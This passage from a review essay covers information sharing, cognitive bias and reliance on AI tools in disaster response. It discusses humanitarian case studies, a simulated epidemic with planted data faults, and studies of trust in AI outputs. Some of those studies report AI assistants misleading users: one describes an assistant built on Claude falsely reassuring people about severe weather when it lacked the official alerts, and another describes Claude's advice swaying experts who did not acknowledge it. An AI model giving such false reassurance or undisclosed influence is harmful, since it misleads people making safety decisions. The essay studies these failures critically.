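Similar obstacles occur in real disasters. *Challenges in humanitarian information management and exchange* (Altay and Labonte, 2014) reviewed evaluations of the response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Technical problems, such as inconsistent formats and inaccessible data, did the most harm to decisions. Coordination between agencies suffered most from their unwillingness to share information and the low priority they gave it. Better software could fix inconsistent formats, but it would do little to make unwilling agencies share their data.

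*The coordination-information bubble in humanitarian response* (Comes, Van de Walle and Van Wassenhove, 2020) describes how responders can form separate "bubbles" when information exchange breaks down. Responders in each place gather their own information, form their own view of the disaster and set their own priorities. Each bubble can work well internally while the overall response is poorly coordinated. The idea comes from 71 interviews about the war in Syria and Typhoon Haiyan, which killed at least 6,200 people in the Philippines in November 2013.

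After Haiyan, communications in the worst-hit towns were so poor that an aid worker might wait half an hour for a web page to open. Responders relied on what they could see and on people they knew. One UN official in the city of Tacloban said of the many needs assessments, "I have never looked at one of them". An aid worker said their organisation chose the town of Guiuan as a base "because it has a port, an airport and was badly hit". This resembles Klein's model of expert decisions, in which experts take the first workable action they think of, and the choice may have been a good one.

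People absorbed in the suffering around them were slow to find out about places they could not see. Guiuan became a response hub only about ten days after the typhoon. One official took ten days to realise how scattered the response was, and said it should have taken two or three but they had been busy.

Even after the phone lines were restored, coordinators in Manila and staff in the field worked from separate information. The coordinators wanted data in standard formats and often left out local data that didn't meet their standards. The first joint needs assessment came out at the end of November, and agencies had to revise it to match local information and republish it a month later. By then, field staff had their own plans and resented "strategic direction" from the capital.

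In Syria, information was also a source of power. Regional offices of the same organisation competed over who owned the data, and agencies that wanted funding or access had reasons to withhold what they knew. Some secrecy was justified, because one interviewee linked published information to kidnappings and the bombing of schools. But even the locations of hospitals and power plants, which every party already knew, were shared only through private channels.

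Interviews are good evidence of how responders understood their own choices, but they can't show how much aid went to the wrong place because of a bubble, or how the same people would have acted with better connections. Comes and colleagues restricted their conclusions to UN agencies and international charities because they had spoken to too few local organisations.

The UN organizes aid agencies into "clusters" that each work on one kind of aid, such as shelter or logistics. A later paper, *Orchestrating coordination among humanitarian organizations*, finds that trust and coordination suffer when the agency leading a cluster also runs its own operations on the ground. The finding comes from a theory built on field evidence and from a computer simulation. It suggests one reason agencies might withhold information from the body set up to collect it.

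### An epidemic in three countries

These studies don't show what a team would do if it had all the data it needed on its own laptops. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this, held in The Hague in January 2020. The participants were 21 people with experience of crisis work, from organisations such as the Red Cross, MapAction and the US State Department, and three students, included because real teams often have newcomers.

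Thirteen participants were analysts, who turn raw data into maps and tables, and eleven were decision-makers. They formed three groups, each responsible for one country in a fictional epidemic. The analysts worked alone for two and a half hours before the decision-makers joined them. Each group then had an hour to allocate a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres among districts.

The researchers adapted data from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic and deliberately added two faults. They split the records of each country's worst-hit district among the analysts. In Noruwi, one of the countries, the district of Niprusxem had 310 cases over four months, but each analyst's file contained cases from only one of those months. The other 13 districts were complete in every file.

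No single file ranked Niprusxem among the four worst districts. The last column adds an invented rule in which a group divides 50 centres in proportion to recorded cases.

| File used | Cases shown in Niprusxem | Rank among 14 districts | Centres out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 only | 5 | 14th | 0 |
| Month 2 only | 20 | 14th | 1 |
| Month 3 only | 125 | 5th | 4 |
| Month 4 only | 160 | 5th | 5 |
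| All four months | 310 | 1st | 9 |

The second fault concerned hospital capacity. One member of each group had the number of beds at each facility, while everyone else had the same table with that column empty. Bed numbers matter because a district with 200 patients and 180 beds may need less help than one with 80 patients and no beds.

The design draws on "hidden profile" experiments, in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. These groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Here, participants could keep their files open and talk from the start, which should have made the missing facts easier to find.

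All three groups noticed that their case files differed, but none merged the files, and all three used the wrong numbers to place their treatment centres. No group noticed the gap in the capacity data.

### How the wrong numbers survived

In the Noruwi group, one analyst looked up Niprusxem, found data for only month 2 and thought it strange. One colleague had only month 3, and another had only month 4. An analyst in one of the groups suggested uploading everything to a shared folder so he could merge it. One group warned the other two that their members had received different data.

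Often, one person then uploaded a file and everyone else began to work from it. The data no longer differed between laptops, which removed the most visible sign that something was wrong. People could now agree on the number of cases because they were all reading the same incomplete file.

In the third half-hour, the groups turned mainly to working with the data, building maps, graphs and tables. They began to talk more about fixing the data again when they realised that the files were still faulty, but by then they had about an hour or less left. One analyst called the data quality "questionable" and thought it pointless to start analysing the data with 20 minutes left. In the last half-hour, the groups mostly interpreted what they had and discussed what to recommend.

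The decision-makers gave the groups another chance to deal with the flawed data by asking early on why some areas of a map were empty and whether they could trust the data. An analyst replied that the data were not very clean and that group members had received different datasets. Nobody insisted on seeing the other datasets, colleagues who had the missing numbers did not speak up, and discussion turned to where the centres should go. One decision-maker said that "indecision kills" and that experience had taught them to decide on very little data.

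That is often true, for example when people would die while a team waited another hour for a drone report. Altay and Labonte similarly advise against needs assessments that take so long that their results lose value. But the groups in The Hague did not need to wait for new information, and adding 5, 20, 125 and 160 would have taken less time than drawing the map.

Doing the same for a whole dataset was slightly harder. The analysts needed to add only the missing months for the one district. Each row represented one case, so pasting four files together would have counted the cases in the other 13 districts four times and put Niprusxem in seventh place. Deleting identical rows would not have solved this, because the files had no case numbers and two real patients could have identical rows. Some of the analysts may have put off the merge because it looked like a long job rather than because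 they didn't care about the fault.

Participants probably missed the empty bed column for another reason. A blank column doesn't contradict other data the way two files with different case counts do, and these participants were used to blanks. In the original Ebola records, 58% of facilities had no complete information on beds. This explanation fits what happened, but the experiment did not test it.

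### How much three groups can establish

Paulus and colleagues attribute the failure to time pressure and suggest that a wish for harmony in the group may have contributed. The observers' notes better support time pressure, since participants complained about the time. But every group had the same deadline, and none had a member whose job was to merge the files, so nobody can tell how much the deadline mattered.

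The experiment also has only three data points, because the members of each group made one decision together. If half of all such teams failed to merge their files, all three groups would still fail one time in eight. The result shows that experienced people can notice a fault and leave it in place, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

The participants knew they were in a simulation. They may have taken messy data as part of the game, or been less careful because no patient would suffer. In a real epidemic, people might check more thoroughly, or the greater pressure might make them check less. The researchers don't report how many beds each group gave to its worst district, so it is unknown how much the flawed data harmed the final decisions. A group could have had the wrong number and still put a centre in the right place, perhaps because it also considered which districts were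 near a border.

### Looking for support afterwards

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports a view already held. After the groups placed their centres, Paulus and colleagues told participants that ten new datasets were available and asked which ones they wanted. Five of the datasets supported the choice of priority district, for instance by indicating that many health workers there had caught the disease, and the other five contradicted it, for instance by indicating that few had.

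The 17 people in the analysis asked for an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. If people in general had no preference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 90 tests (p = 0.011). This calculation assumes that the 17 answers are independent, which may not hold because several of these people had just spent an hour agreeing on the same decision.

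Participants may also have made this choice for practical reasons rather than to prove themselves right. A team that has just sent most of its treatment centres to a district can use data on infected health workers there. Opposing evidence still made up 38% of what participants requested.

The researchers argue from these results that biased data and confirmation bias reinforce each other, so that a wrong first decision leads people to look for more evidence in its favour. That could well happen, and it would resemble the data gaps in Yemen, which Paulus and colleagues found could sustain themselves through funding. But every group in The Hague had faulty data, and a group with perfect data might have preferred supporting datasets just as strongly. If so, the faults did not strengthen that preference. The participants also never received the datasets they chose, so the results don't show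 whether the new data would have changed their minds.

A later experiment with the same lead researcher did not find the effect in crisis experts. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) asked people online whether they would help a company field-test an AI and satellite tool for assessing crises. Participants then chose from five summaries in favour of such tools and five against. The table compares the two studies.

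| Participants | Number | Supporting items chosen | Opposing items chosen | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic experiment | 17 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.011 |
| Online: crisis experts | 21 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.602 |
| Online: government and non-profit workers | 50 | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.089 |
| Online: general public | 459 | 1.75 | 1.38 | Below 0.001 |

The online experts, who averaged almost 11 years' experience, asked for slightly more opposing than supporting information. The researchers suggest that experience made them more critical. But most participants in The Hague were experienced too, so experience alone can't explain the difference between the two studies. The online experts answered a yes-or-no question alone, about a familiar argument over technology and privacy, whereas the participants in The Hague had just committed themselves to a plan in front of colleagues. That commitment may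 matter more than experience, but neither study varied the level of commitment.

The online study doesn't establish that experts are less prone to confirmation bias than other people, either. The differences between its three groups could be due to chance (p = 0.312), and a sample of 21 could easily miss a moderate effect. The two studies make confirmation bias a plausible reason for persistent errors in crisis teams, but the evidence is too thin and mixed to call it the main one.

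There was clearer evidence that the experts showed a related bias called anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. The researchers mentioned either a country that had received $60,000 in UN COVID-19 funding or one that had received $58 million, then asked the experts to estimate the average amount given to a country. Experts who had seen the larger figure gave higher estimates. An early count of five cases might hold down later estimates in the same way, although the experts in this task did not have to revise an estimate as new data arrived.

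The experts also rated other people's decisions as more biased than their own. Someone with that view may question a colleague's file but see no reason to have their own checked.

### Training people to check

The epidemic experiment did not test any remedy. The paper proposes "mindful debiasing", which broadly means paying closer attention to where information comes from and to one's own thinking. It calls for others to test this approach.

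The most relevant test of training comes from outside disaster response. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports on 290 graduate students who took a single session designed to reduce confirmation bias, either before or after solving a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Those who trained first were 19% less likely to choose the worse solution, the one that supported the hypothesis suggested by the case.

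This result is encouraging because the students applied the lesson without a reminder. The training would probably help an official who is too attached to a first explanation, such as one who blames a burst main for flooding from a failing levee. It is less clear that it would have helped in The Hague, where people had already recognised the fault but needed time to fix it, and a trained analyst would still have had only 20 minutes left.

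Working in a group does not always stop people from acting on flawed data either. ACAPS (2016), which analyses humanitarian crises, warns analysts to consider how complete their evidence is and advises that techniques for reducing bias usually work better in groups. This advice is reasonable when members compare what they know, but in the epidemic experiment, everyone had a chance to spot the differences and the group still settled on one person's version.

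### Shared files and machine outputs

No participant in the epidemic experiment used an AI tool to analyse the cases, so the experiment can't show how a team would treat a damage map or a summary from a language model. But the problem with relying on a shared file is the same whether a person or a program made it. Once the analysts had all opened the same file, their agreement was no evidence that it was right. Likewise, if every desk in an emergency operations centre opens the same AI-generated map, agreement between the desks is no evidence that the map is right.

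Teams might check a machine's output even less than a colleague's, but this is conjecture. They might not question a finished map because it looks final, and there may be nobody in the room who can explain how the software made it. But people can also be more suspicious of software, as the commander in Rotterdam was. Experiments that include AI advice are better evidence on this than an experiment without it.

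Software could also have prevented this mistake. A program that compared the files could have flagged that they covered different months for one district, and it would not have skipped the check under deadline pressure. But a program without that check could have merged the files and produced a neat map with Niprusxem in seventh place. The outcome would depend on whether the developers had anticipated that a district's data might be split this way.

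Using AI may also make errors in the data harder to notice. The groups in The Hague could see that their files disagreed, and people sitting a few chairs away had the missing cases. When a model misses water damage under an intact roof, everyone receives the same wrong label, and the evidence against it may be in an inspector's notebook at another agency. The team would have to overcome the obstacles found in Rotterdam and Haiti before it knew there was an error to correct.

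People sometimes refuse to pass on flawed output, as the researchers running CLARKE did with its labels for Dekle Beach. They knew the model well, and reviewing the results before release was part of their job. In The Hague, checking the data was everybody's responsibility, and each group had a presentation to finish. One deployment and one small experiment can't prove that this difference in roles explains the different outcomes, but the next experiment could easily vary the roles.

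## When do responders rely on machine outputs, and when should they?

Checking the labels on a damage map helps a duty officer avoid acting on the software's mistakes, but checking every label takes up the time the software saved. Studies of this trade-off often report how much people "trust" a tool, but they use the word for three things. Stated trust is what people say in a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they follow the tool's output. Calibrated reliance is using the output when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is not.

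Responders over-rely on a machine output when they follow it even though it is wrong. For example, a dispatcher sends an ambulance down a road that an AI summary lists as open, although a crew has just radioed that the bridge is out. Rejecting or ignoring a correct output is under-reliance. A coordinator who had a bad map last week might leave a street unsearched even though this week's map correctly marks its houses as destroyed.

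People's accounts of how they use a tool can be unreliable. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. The study was not about disasters, and the 86% does not by itself show over-reliance, because following good advice is sensible.

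Counting how often people follow a tool isn't enough either. Suppose software labels 100 roads as open or blocked and gets 80 right. Three officers use the labels, and each assumes the opposite of any label she rejects.

| Officer | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Roads she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Rejects one label in five at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
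| Rejects mostly the wrong labels | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

Both officers follow 80 labels, but one gets 68 roads right and the other gets 92. Rejecting labels indiscriminately is less accurate here than following all of them. Rejecting labels helps only when most of the rejected ones are wrong, so studies need to record separately how people respond to correct and incorrect labels.

### What the disaster studies measured

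Few studies of AI in disaster response do this. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies and sorted them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Many of the results they report concern how well software works, such as how accurately it sorted tweets after an earthquake in Pakistan. They meant to exclude purely theoretical papers but describe at least two of the included studies as conceptual.

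In experiments on anchoring by Rastogi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25. So under time pressure, they followed about half of the wrong predictions. However, the participants were not experts, and one of the tasks was predicting students' performance at school.

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of drones in triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. Seven people monitored a simulated drone mission with and without an AI assistant, and each task lasted about five minutes. Their mean trust rating was 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over two questions about whether the assistant felt reliable and whether its behaviour was predictable.

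The paper does not describe any of the seven participants as responders, though all had played video games that need fast keyboard input. They found the work less mentally demanding with the assistant, rating it 1.43 instead of 2.29. But the researchers did not vary how often the assistant was right, so the study cannot show whether it deserved its score of 4.64. That score would be encouraging if the assistant was accurate, but worrying if it was not. Saha and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

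Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, claim a much larger benefit from shared decisions. They recruited six experts in fields such as emergency response and logistics, who worked in teams of three with five AI agents on a simulated chemical spill. Casualties averaged 31.5 when the experts could see the agents' evidence and reassign tasks, compared with 112.9 when a commander could only accept or reject the AI's complete plan. Trust ratings were 8.7 and 3.1 out of 10, respectively.

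All of those casualties were simulated, and the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy. They report averages over 20 runs of each setup. If they divided the runs evenly, each expert took part in about 30, so practice could have affected the results. The paper also lists an email address in another person's name for its first author. The study is weak evidence for anything beyond the idea that experts dislike having to approve a plan they can't inspect.

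### Trauma teams with a fallible adviser

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a better experiment, from emergency medicine, which tested professionals under time pressure and gave them some deliberately wrong advice. In 12 simulated cases, 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked on some cases alone, on some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and on others with a summary and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make nine recommendations right and three wrong.

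Participants were more likely to decide correctly with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone did not clearly help, but it also did not clearly do worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a recommendation is better. Neither form of help slowed decisions.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view. Some used it to check their own judgment, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

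This result is encouraging because imperfect advice still helped professionals overall. It is less informative about over-reliance. If a third of the cases came with recommendations, each participant saw about four, and on average only one of them was wrong. A damage model could be wrong much more often in an unfamiliar disaster.

The timing of advice matters as well as its accuracy. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's prediction first, and extra time helped them move away from it. Mastrianni and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people made a first decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Extra time made those people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Time pressure may make people stick with whichever answer comes first, much as a first report of a burst main can shape how an officer interprets later calls.

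Showing advice later could therefore prevent people from anchoring on the machine, but it can also slow them down. In a third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice first, with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments used experts in the task.

People can also follow a machine they have just seen fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual-reality study, led by the University of California, Merced, in which an AI robot guided people through a burning building. Nearly three in five followed it into virtual mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes. Trained firefighters, or people in a real fire, might behave differently.

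### What helps people spot a wrong output

A display can show how confident the model is, or how accurate it has been on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these two displays in *Beyond Predictions*, a study of 272 members of the US public. Participants judged whether 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, and most had help from a model that was right about 32 of them. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also learned that it was 80% accurate overall, saw a confidence score for each prediction, or saw how often it had been right about similar people.

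Participants did better when given any information about the model's performance. Confidence scores and the model's accuracy on similar people both helped them tell when to follow the model, though accuracy on similar people helped slightly more. For a damage map, the equivalent would be a note that the model is usually right about collapsed houses but often wrong about minor damage.

Participants in the experiment learned the correct answer after every decision, including ten practice ones, so they could work out how far to trust a high score. In a disaster, a coordinator who ignores a damage label may never find out whether it was right. A system can also report its accuracy on similar cases only if somebody has checked such cases. Even with plenty of records, the program that Behzad and colleagues trained to predict the main model's mistakes was right only 66% of the time.

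Asking a language model to state its own weakness did not work in one recent test. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an assistant built on Claude by replaying 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had an alert in force, and defined false reassurance as giving the impression that conditions were calm.

| What the assistant had | Cases with false reassurance |
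|---|---|
| The official alerts | 0 of 69 |
| No alerts | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| No alerts, but an instruction to disclose that it could not see them | 31 of 69 (45%) |

The difference between the two versions without alerts could easily be due to chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. No reply explicitly denied that there was an alert, so users would have had no false statement to check. Giving the assistant the alerts removed the false reassurance, but with the same neutral instructions it raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where there was no alert. A version with more careful instructions raised none. One person labelled all the alert-case replies, and the test measured what the assistant wrote, not what users then did.

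Mastrianni and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations of AI outputs reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs and others in which they increased it. An explanation can also raise medical staff's confidence in an AI system even when they think the explanation is poor. On a damage map, a useful explanation might highlight the pixels behind a "destroyed" label, so that an analyst could see that the label was based on a shadow. But the analyst needs the image and enough time to look at it.

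Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This can make them less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether those are right or wrong. The officer who got 68 roads right showed the same random scepticism. Users also tend to find these systems less useful.

When a recommendation shows its sources, an officer can check them and notice, for example, that a road report is from yesterday. In the pilot described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), the software logged each recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources. Municipal staff, who had worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, then rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5. The researchers say that the logs increased trust. But more trust does not necessarily help staff judge when to rely on the software,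 because a timestamped log can make a bad recommendation look more credible even if nobody checks it.

The case for training rests mostly on practitioners' opinions. Some emergency managers told Greenberg and Anderson they worried that staff without guidance and training, particularly less experienced ones, would miss errors in language models' outputs and base decisions on them. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on workshops with US emergency managers, reports that using ChatGPT in training improved engagement but also made people anxious about accuracy and over-reliance. That anxiety might lead them to check outputs more carefully, or just to reject more of them. CLARKE's developers asked the people they trained whether they expected to use the system, but the answers don't show whether those people could spot its mistakes.

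### Why a high score can be wrong

A confidence score is a calculation from what the model learned, and it can be high for a building unlike any in the training data. Many image models give each category a raw score and then convert these into shares that add up to 100%. With two categories whose raw scores are *a* and *b*, the share for the first is:

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If "damaged" gets a raw score of 4 and "undamaged" gets 1, the share for "damaged" is about 95%. The two shares must add up to 100%, so no share is left for the possibility that the roof resembles neither category.

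Suppose a model has learned from American hurricanes that blue sheeting on a roof usually means damage. In tests on those hurricanes, 95 of every 100 buildings that score 95% are damaged, so the score is accurate there. An agency then uses the model in a town where blue sheeting is an ordinary roofing material. Buildings with blue sheeting still score 95%, but perhaps only 20 in 100 have any damage. An officer who checks only low-scoring labels will skip these, even though most of them are wrong.

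Other kinds of model have the same weakness. The one that Behzad and colleagues used combines many decision trees, and its confidence score reflects how strongly the trees support an answer. But the trees were all trained on the same records, so they can be wrong together, like the Nevada seismic stations that shared a faulty connection. Developers can also use artificial examples to train a model to give low scores to unfamiliar data. This makes training more complicated, and the examples still have to resemble the unfamiliar data that the model will later receive.

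A misleading confidence score can undermine safeguards that depend on it. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. In their experiment, this approach combined with explanations reduced anchoring. In the town with blue roofs, it would give analysts the least time to check the worst labels, because those labels had high confidence scores.

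Whether responders should check an output depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm acting on it would do if it were. Suppose a radio call to confirm that a road is open takes five minutes, and sending an ambulance down a blocked road wastes 50. Calling first is worthwhile if the chance that the road is blocked is above 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If the road is labeled open with a score of 95%, the dispatcher should send the ambulance without calling, provided the score is accurate. But if labels with that score are right only 60% of the time in this disaster, skipping the call saves five minutes and wastes an average of 20. The dispatcher therefore needs some local evidence of how accurate the labels are, such as the results of the first 20 road checks, as well as the score.

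### Too little trust or too much?

What practitioners say mostly suggests that they distrust machine outputs. Participants in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops lacked confidence in the accuracy of current models, and some feared being unable to challenge actions based on AI. Call-takers seem to want AI to start with low-stakes work. In a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported by Carey (2026) in *Survey*, respondents thought AI should begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The survey also found that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI.

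Officials may also prefer the word of a person they know to a machine's output. Susan Wolfinbarger, formerly of the US State Department, told a panel that moving from phoning a friend to trusting "a big black box is a tall order", according to ADF Magazine. After Hurricane Laura, officials in Louisiana intended to reject virtual inspections altogether.

None of this proves that responders reject useful tools. An agency may go without a product because it can't afford one. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial products as extremely costly. Jensen and colleagues point out that buyers also have little standardised information about how products perform, so caution may be the right response. For example, a planner who distrusted CLARKE's road labels in the May 2026 exercise would have been correct.

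The opposite worry is that a definite-looking output hides uncertainty. Aaron Opdyke, a disaster risk specialist at the World Bank, told the same panel that "AI models present a very definitive answer, but there still is inherent uncertainty". For example, in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike after Hurricane Isaias. He published it, but it was inaccurate. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard about the case from a meteorologist, says in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". He had wanted local organisations to take the risk seriously, and a polished graphic served that purpose even though it was wrong.

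This single second-hand anecdote doesn't establish how often responders over-rely on AI, but it does show how officials could distrust AI and still rely on it. Bittle reports that most agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, while Myers and other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local departments. An official could tell an interviewer that AI is unreliable, vote against buying a product, and still copy a chatbot's answer into a briefing.

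An experiment could distinguish between the two positions by giving working dispatchers or analysts a tool with planted errors and comparing them with colleagues who have no tool.

| Measure | If responders distrust useful tools | If definite-looking outputs mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that they follow | Well below 100% | Nearly all |
| Wrong outputs that they follow | Few | Nearly as large a share as of the correct ones |
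| Decisions compared with those of colleagues without the tool | Little better, even when it is right | Better when it is right and worse when it is wrong |

Some of the errors should come from bad inputs, such as a shrunken image or an outdated road list, while the display looks the same as usual. Researchers would need about 100 independent decisions about wrong outputs to estimate how often people follow them, to within ten percentage points. A tool that is right 90% of the time would produce that many wrong outputs only after about 1,000 decisions, so waiting for natural mistakes would be slow. Experiments of this kind with emergency managers or dispatchers are hard to find.

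For now, over-reliance seems a more pressing danger than under-reliance when an officer has an output on the screen and a minute to decide. The interviews mostly concern tools in general, whereas in Rastogi's experiments and the robot study, people acted on particular outputs. But those people may not have been responders, and the trauma study suggests that professionals can benefit from advice that is sometimes wrong.

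### Public trust in alerts written by AI

The public also has to decide whether to act on a machine's output, such as an alert drafted by AI. Agencies have a reason to use AI for alerts because emergency managers, Bittle writes, tend to use jargon and leave out information when they write their own.

Texas Connect (2025) reports University of Texas research in which people often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones. The AI messages caused more concern, while the human ones made people feel safer. One of the researchers argued that feeling safe could make people less inclined to prepare. That is plausible, but people who are concerned may still not prepare.

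Telling people that AI wrote a message has benefits and drawbacks. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that labelling a public health message as AI-generated made it less credible and reduced the information people retained by 17%, which could matter if an alert names the only safe road out of town. But people who learned about the AI only afterwards lost considerable trust in the organisation, which could make them less likely to believe its next warning. Surveys in the US and UK, described in the Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises*, found that disclosure increased trust in crisis messages, especially when a person had overseen the AI. Mentioning human oversight may explain some of the difference between these findings.

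People also distinguish between an agency that uses AI and an AI system that issues warnings itself. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and were more inclined to protect themselves when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A false severe warning from an AI system could therefore lead people to act even if the government's warning was mild.

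## Which safeguards keep bad data from becoming bad decisions?

An officer with a minute to decide can check very little, so it is usually easiest to catch bad data before it reaches the screen. Some checks take a fraction of a second once set up. Others require people to inspect buildings in person, which takes hours but can reveal damage that no aerial image shows.

### Separate links and full-size images

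The false ShakeAlert warning in Nevada involved several stations that shared faulty communications. A network operator can guard against this by giving neighbouring stations separate links, which costs money but doesn't delay warnings. Alternatively, the software can count all the stations on one link as a single station when deciding whether enough stations agree. It then has to wait for the P-wave to reach more stations. The wave travels at roughly 6 km a second, so waiting for a station 30 km farther away adds about five seconds, which is how long ShakeAlert typically takes to issue an alert.

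Both remedies require extra sensors. Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues report in *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (2025) that Africa has 37 weather radar stations, while Europe and the United States have 636 for a similar population and land area. Forecasters with only one radar for a whole region can't compare its readings with those from a nearby radar.

For drone images, Manzini and colleagues recommend running the damage model on site with the crew. At 10 megabits a second, the 14.1 GB of images from Branford would take more than three hours to send, while a table of the model's labels would take about a second. The May 2026 exercise didn't measure the time saved, because the teams still uploaded their maps.

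Staff at the emergency operations centre still need something they can check. The crew could send them full-resolution cut-outs of the buildings instead of a reduced map of the whole area. For 46 houses, each ten metres square with a three-metre margin in case the outlines are misplaced, cut-outs as sharp as the Mayo map would total about 43 million pixels. That is roughly as many as one high-resolution phone photograph. This procedure has not been tested, and the cut-outs would leave out the roads between the houses.

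Agencies and developers can also agree before the hurricane season on the coarsest image a model may label. Developers can find that limit by shrinking labeled images until the model's scores drop. A limit of 5 cm per pixel, the coarse end of CLARKE's usual training images, would have excluded the shrunken Dekle Beach map. It would also have excluded the Pennsylvania images, whose main problem was probably the unfamiliar mountains. An untested limit could therefore exclude usable images.

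### Checks before the model runs

Software can enforce a limit on image quality by reading the pixel size from the file. At Dekle Beach, people who knew the model enforced the limit. Similar checks could catch several other faults.

| What the software looks for | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|
| Pixels larger than the agreed limit | A drone map that a crew shrank to send faster |
| A reading that stays exactly the same for several seconds | A frozen value from a seabed earthquake station |
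| Files that cover different months for the same district | An epidemic count divided among several analysts |
| A report older than the limit for its subject | A list of open roads from yesterday |

Each check misses some versions of the fault it is meant to catch. For example, an image that has been shrunk and then enlarged will pass the pixel-size limit even though the lost detail is still missing.

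Checks can also reject good data. Suppose a river gauge has never recorded more than 6 metres, and the software discards anything higher as impossible. If the gauge transmits 7.2 metres in a record flood, the software deletes a correct reading that responders urgently need. It is safer to mark the reading as suspect and show it to the duty officer beside readings from neighbouring gauges. An earthquake alert leaves no time for this, so developers have to decide in advance whether a doubtful reading should count.

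Misaligned building outlines are too common in drone maps for responders to reject every map that has them. At Dekle Beach, Manzini and colleagues moved the outlines by an average of 31 pixels. If each of their 13 adjustments took 30 seconds, correcting the outlines of all 46 buildings took less than seven minutes. At that rate, a map with 4,600 buildings would take almost 11 hours. Correction raised the model's score only slightly in the developers' larger test. When a search team is waiting, it probably makes sense to correct the outlines on the streets where they are furthest off and mark the rest as uncorrected.

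### Models that abstain or give a range

A model can also abstain, leaving a building without a label. In the simplest version, the software withholds every label with a confidence score below some limit. Suppose a model labels 1,000 buildings and gets 800 right, but only 180 of the 300 labels with the lowest scores are right. Withholding those 300 raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 89% (620 of 700). One analyst would still need ten hours to assess the other 300 buildings at two minutes each.

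Confidence scores are a useful safeguard only if wrong labels tend to get low scores. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission by a group of European science academies, warns that models can be overconfident on unfamiliar data. It calls for tools that detect when data fall outside what a model has learned. One such tool measures how much a new image differs from the training images and withholds the labels if the difference is too large.

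A model that abstains when an image looks unlike its training data might flag a mountain valley if it was trained only on images of flat coast. It probably would not flag a town where blue sheeting is an ordinary roofing material, because the training images contain plenty of blue sheeting as a sign of damage. The studies of overconfidence that SAPEA cites come from machine learning in general, so they support abstaining but don't establish where to set the limit for a damage map.

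For a total or a ranking, a range is often more useful than no answer, and one way to get a range is to run a second method. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking the communes (local districts) of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. One combined indicators chosen from theory, and the other derived the pattern statistically. Both used the same data, but many of the communes that one method ranked as most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other ranking.

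An agency that had run only one method would not have known how much its ranking depended on the choice of method. The disagreement between methods doesn't show which ranking is right, and inspectors can't determine that either, because there is no ground truth for vulnerability.

### Provenance, times and grey areas

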